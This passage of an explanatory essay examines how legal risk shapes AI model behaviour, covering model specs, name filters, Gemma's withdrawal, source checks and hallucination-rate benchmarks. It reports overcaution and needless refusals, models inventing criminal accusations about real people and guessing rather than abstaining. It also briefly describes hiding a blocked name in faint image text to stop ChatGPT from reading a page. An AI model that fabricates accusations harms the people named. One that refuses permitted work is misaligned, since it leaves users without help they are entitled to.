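A written specification, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec, covers the model's own behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and legal and communications staff are among those who give input. Lawyers can therefore influence the rules, though OpenAI does not publish which rules came from them.

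The developer then turns the rules into training examples and scores. The penalty for a false answer determines how sure the model must be before answering pays. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a false answer loses k points. If the answer has a chance c of being correct, answering earns on average

c − k × (1 − c)

This exceeds zero, the score for abstaining, when c is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 19 points, it should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. Matching the earlier refusal threshold, where an answer earned one cent and a false one cost $20, would take a penalty of 1,999 points, and the model would need to be 99.95% sure.

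Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published penalties calculated this way, and a model's estimate of its own confidence is rarely that precise. But the calculation shows how a legal cost can become an alignment target even if nothing in training mentions lawsuits.

Developers can also control answers outside training, through system prompts and filters. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation and can change overnight. Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private, so outsiders who notice a new refusal often can't tell whether it came from training or from an added instruction. Filters can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model has learned.

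Before release, the developer tests the model against its rules. OpenAI published one set of these tests in March 2026. After release, a complaint can lead to a filter the same day, or to a new test question and training example for the next model. OpenAI says its Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and that training may lag behind changes to the document. A complaint may therefore affect a filter long before it affects the model.

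### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states three goals: to empower users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". OpenAI later explained that these goals are not direct instructions to the model, though they help settle how to apply an ambiguous rule.

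The rules have different levels of authority. Users can't override those at the highest level, which include prohibitions on breaking the law and contributing to physical harm. If two of these rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction, which in a conversation usually means declining. Most other rules apply unless users change them.

OpenAI treats false claims about real people mainly as mistakes. It lists "potentially damaging information about a person" alongside wrong medication doses, and its suggested remedies include avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. An August 2026 update, announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters in cases like the one where Bard was asked what Peter Henderson was accused of. An assistant that notices the question presumes an accusation can reply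 that it knows of none, which is more useful than refusing to answer and much safer than inventing one.

OpenAI also counts needless caution as a fault. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant breaks the rules if it demands an ethical justification before helping. To discourage businesses that build on its models from restricting users too much, OpenAI relies partly on competition, since it expects such businesses to lose customers. This pressure, which also discourages refusals in the threshold model, works only where users notice the refusal and can switch to another service.

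Anthropic's equivalent is a document called Claude's constitution, released in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic asks Claude to take into account the legal, financial and reputational harm its behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight in its advice. If Claude would normally help a journalist with a critical story, it should also help when the story is about Anthropic. The constitution treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, and its examples of overcaution include refusing because of unlikely harms and adding unnecessary warnings. Its guidance on real people is more general and includes privacy as one of several values to weigh.

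OpenAI's staff consider legal risk when they write the rules, while Anthropic also asks the model to consider it in particular cases. Anthropic's approach can handle situations that nobody foresaw, but a model that overestimates the chance of a lawsuit could refuse too much unless the warnings about overcaution prevent this.

Neither document is complete. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may omit details. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training and is very brief on the company's more specific guidelines. Those guidelines might settle, for example, where to draw the line on medical or psychological advice, which is what a negligence suit would be about.

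A published rule is also a target that models don't always meet. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, focusing on cases where a developer's own model judged whether answers from that developer's models followed its rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against an earlier Anthropic constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and a judge from the same company may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

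### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It stopped partway through its answer and displayed an error. Users soon found other names that caused the same error, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. The company did not give individual explanations for the other names.

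ChatGPT had produced false claims about at least two of these men. One was that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose, and he threatened to sue over it in 2023. Another was an invented sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, had reportedly asked OpenAI to stop using his personal data.

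OpenAI probably blocked these names to prevent further complaints. The sudden stop suggests a filter outside the model, because a model trained to decline would normally write a refusal. Both explanations are inferences, and the first fits Zittrain, another law professor, less well because he had no publicly known dispute with the company.

A filter like this takes minutes to set up and reliably keeps the exact name out of answers, but it also stops a different Brian Hood from getting help with a job application.

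Hidden text could also trigger the filter. Riley Goodside, who is known for finding ways to make language models fail, put the name David Mayer in faint text in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it tried to describe the picture. Anyone who knew a blocked name could therefore keep ChatGPT from reading a page by hiding the name in it.

### Why Google withdrew Gemma

Within days of a letter from Senator Blackburn in 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a broader response than a name filter. Google's stated reason was that the model was not meant for factual questions. Programmers could still use Gemma through Google's API.

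Google did not say that it feared a defamation claim. The timing makes it very likely that Blackburn's letter prompted the decision, but doesn't show whether Google worried more about a court or about the Senate, where Blackburn could question its executives in public. Google probably lost little by closing one way of reaching Gemma, because it gives that smaller model away and has Gemini for ordinary users.

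In effect, Google refused every request made through one website, including requests for harmless help with code, while the model itself stayed the same.

### Checking sources, abstaining and deleting

A source check is slower and more expensive than a name filter, but it acts on claims instead of people. The assistant retrieves documents and drafts an answer. Software then splits the draft into separate claims, looks for a passage that supports each one, and removes or rewrites any claim without support. Such a check would probably have caught the invented links between the Munich publishers and a scam.

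The check fails if the source is wrong or is about someone else with the same name. In the Aachen case, court records of one former professor's conviction would not have supported a claim about another, but a check would have caught the mismatch only if it compared identities as well as words. The checking software also makes mistakes, and a strict setting removes some true claims that the sources word in unfamiliar ways.

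Training a model to abstain needs no documents and works even when the assistant is offline, but the model has to distinguish facts it recalls reliably from those it doesn't. If it can't, making it more cautious removes correct answers along with false ones.

Deleting a single false claim from a model is the hardest of these tasks. Each of a model's parameters contributes to many answers, so there is no separate record to erase, as there would be in a database. An invented accusation may never have been in the training text, because the model assembles it from loose associations each time.

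Suppose an assistant falsely says that an accountant, Jane Doe, was convicted of fraud. The developer can train it to answer no when asked whether she was convicted. The model may still call her "the disgraced accountant", repeat the claim in Spanish, or include her in a list of well-known embezzlers. More forceful training might suppress these versions too, but it could also make the model deny someone else's real conviction. Testers can try a thousand wordings and still miss one that a user later types.

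For this reason, a developer under a court order not to repeat a claim would do better to screen finished answers for that claim, however it is worded, than to rely on retraining. The developer has to screen every answer that might mention Jane Doe for as long as the order lasts. If it releases the model for download, it can't guarantee that anyone will run the screen.

### How often models guess

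Differences between current models show how much room developers have. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, without access to the internet. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The measure of guessing, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

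incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The calculation excludes correct answers, so the rate describes only what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are false.

In tests from autumn 2026, leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

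The table applies such rates to 100 questions. The firm publishes each model's net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, and the other figures are calculated from it. The results for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. All figures are approximate because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
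| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Fable has a higher guess rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly. Argon gives the fewest wrong answers, but leaves half the questions without a full answer. Someone worried about false accusations might prefer Argon, while a student who checks everything might prefer Fable.

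Two comparisons suggest that abstention is largely a design choice. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. OpenAI evidently changed what its model does when it doesn't know an answer more than it changed how much the model knows. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, so a setting on a finished model can also make a large difference.

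The measure has limits. A wrong answer may be a sincere error, made with high but misplaced confidence, and a lucky guess counts as correct. A model also doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have scored zero overall and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025. China's double test addresses the same problem by counting needless refusals separately.

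A court might also hear about other hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. OpenAI's figure and the 50% from Artificial Analysis come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. A plaintiff would quote the 50% and OpenAI its own figure, but neither measures how often the model falsely accuses a person.

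### Three requests under six rules

The next table applies each legal framework to three requests. A user asks whether a named doctor has a criminal record. A 15-year-old tells the assistant that she has been hurting herself. An adult asks for a one-sided essay in favour of rent control or, in China, against a government policy.

Each cell gives the likely response, the main control and the main error to expect, in that order. (P) marks a prediction. (D) means that companies or researchers have documented behaviour of this kind, although causes other than the law may have contributed. The Section 230 row assumes that courts would extend immunity to an assistant's own answers, which seems unlikely.

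| Rule | Allegation against a named person | Teenager describing self-harm | One-sided political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 immunity | Answers freely; general accuracy training; invented crime (P) | Keeps talking; whatever safeguards customers expect; missed crisis (P) | Writes it; no special control; false facts (P) |
| Defamation law | Keeps to its sources or declines; source check or name filter; true allegation withheld (P) | No change; no special control; harm to the user ignored (P) | Writes it; source check on claims about opponents; fair criticism softened (P) |
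| Product liability and negligence | Little change; no special control; invented crime (P) | Offers support and a crisis line; age estimate and crisis detector; people at low risk flagged (D) | Little change; no special control; false facts (P) |
| EU Digital Services Act | Answers from sources; source check and regular testing; false source repeated (P) | Offers support and a crisis line; tests of long conversations; people at low risk flagged (P) | Writes it, perhaps with a note; tests for effects on elections; needless balancing (P) |
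| Duty to answer lawful requests | Answers; source check; invented crime (P) | Answers in more detail; settings that a parent controls; dangerous detail (P) | Writes it for any side; training to follow instructions; essay mistaken for a neutral account (P) |
| China's producer rule | Answers about private people, declines about leaders; keyword filter and retrieval; true criticism withheld (P) | Points to help; keyword filter; ordinary sadness blocked (P) | Often refuses; training and filters; peaceful criticism withheld (D) |

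In the United States, the doctor's case depends most on whether he is a public figure. If he is, the actual malice rule gives the developer less reason to check sources before the doctor complains. Refusing to answer would be safe for the developer either way, but a patient with good reason to ask would learn nothing. The assistant would do better to report what court records or named newspapers show, and to say so if they show nothing.

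Defamation law is irrelevant in the teenager's case because the reply accuses nobody. The pressure comes from product liability, and the clearest documented change is developers' safeguards for minors. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. The entry for the Digital Services Act is less certain because it isn't clear whether the strictest duties cover ordinary chat as well as search.

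The rent control essay carries almost no legal risk in the United States, where an opinion about policy can't be defamatory. If an assistant refuses to write it, the most likely reasons are company policy, a flaw in training or fear of bad publicity. OpenAI lets users explicitly choose a point of view within its safety rules, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions". Anthropic's constitution treats a persuasive essay written on request as a performance, so Claude isn't being dishonest when it argues only one side.

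The main exception is persuasion aimed at particular people, as when an assistant writes 50,000 messages, each adjusted to a voter's fears, rather than one essay on rent control for a debating club. OpenAI's rules prohibit targeted political manipulation. A state rule requiring viewpoint neutrality might apply to the essay but not to the messages, if the developer sold the same service to every party.

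### One version or several

A developer that operates in many countries can follow the strictest rule everywhere or vary the assistant by country. The choice depends on how many useful answers the strict rule would remove elsewhere and on the cost of maintaining another version.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one country's law requires an assistant to refuse 2% of requests, all of which it could lawfully answer elsewhere. The assistant receives 500 million requests a month from other countries and earns one cent from each answer. If the developer applied the rule everywhere, it would lose ten million answers a month, worth $100,000. If a separate version costs $60,000 a month to test and maintain, the developer will vary the assistant by country. If the law affects only 0.2% of requests, the loss is $10,000 a month, and a single strict version is cheaper. Users in other countries then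 lose a million lawful answers a month because of a law that doesn't apply to them.

A developer can easily switch on filters and system prompts for one country, but training a second model is expensive, so rules built into training tend to spread, as they did from DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. A developer can also leave a country, as OpenAI did for about four weeks in 2023 when Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT.

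OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows for national differences. It says that adapting the assistant to a region should not override anything above the lowest level of rules, except where legal compliance requires it. That exception is wide enough to include a law against true statements. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially those that could affect fundamental rights. Users could test that promise by asking ChatGPT the same questions from two countries and comparing any differences in the answers with what OpenAI had disclosed.

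The Oversight Board's tests from Australia suggest that some refusals spread to other countries without anyone deciding they should. A developer that wants to limit a rule to one country therefore has to test the assistant in others too.

Rules that protect the user are easier to confine to one country than rules that protect the person described. A developer can usually use a teenager's internet connection or account to tell roughly where she is, and apply her country's safeguards. But when someone in Canada asks about a German doctor, the user's location doesn't show where the doctor lives or which law protects his reputation. If a filter on his name works only for users in Germany, his former patients in Canada can still read a false accusation against him.

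Blocking the name everywhere solves that problem, and the developer loses little because few people ask about any one doctor. This may be why ChatGPT would not write the name of an Australian mayor for American users in 2024.
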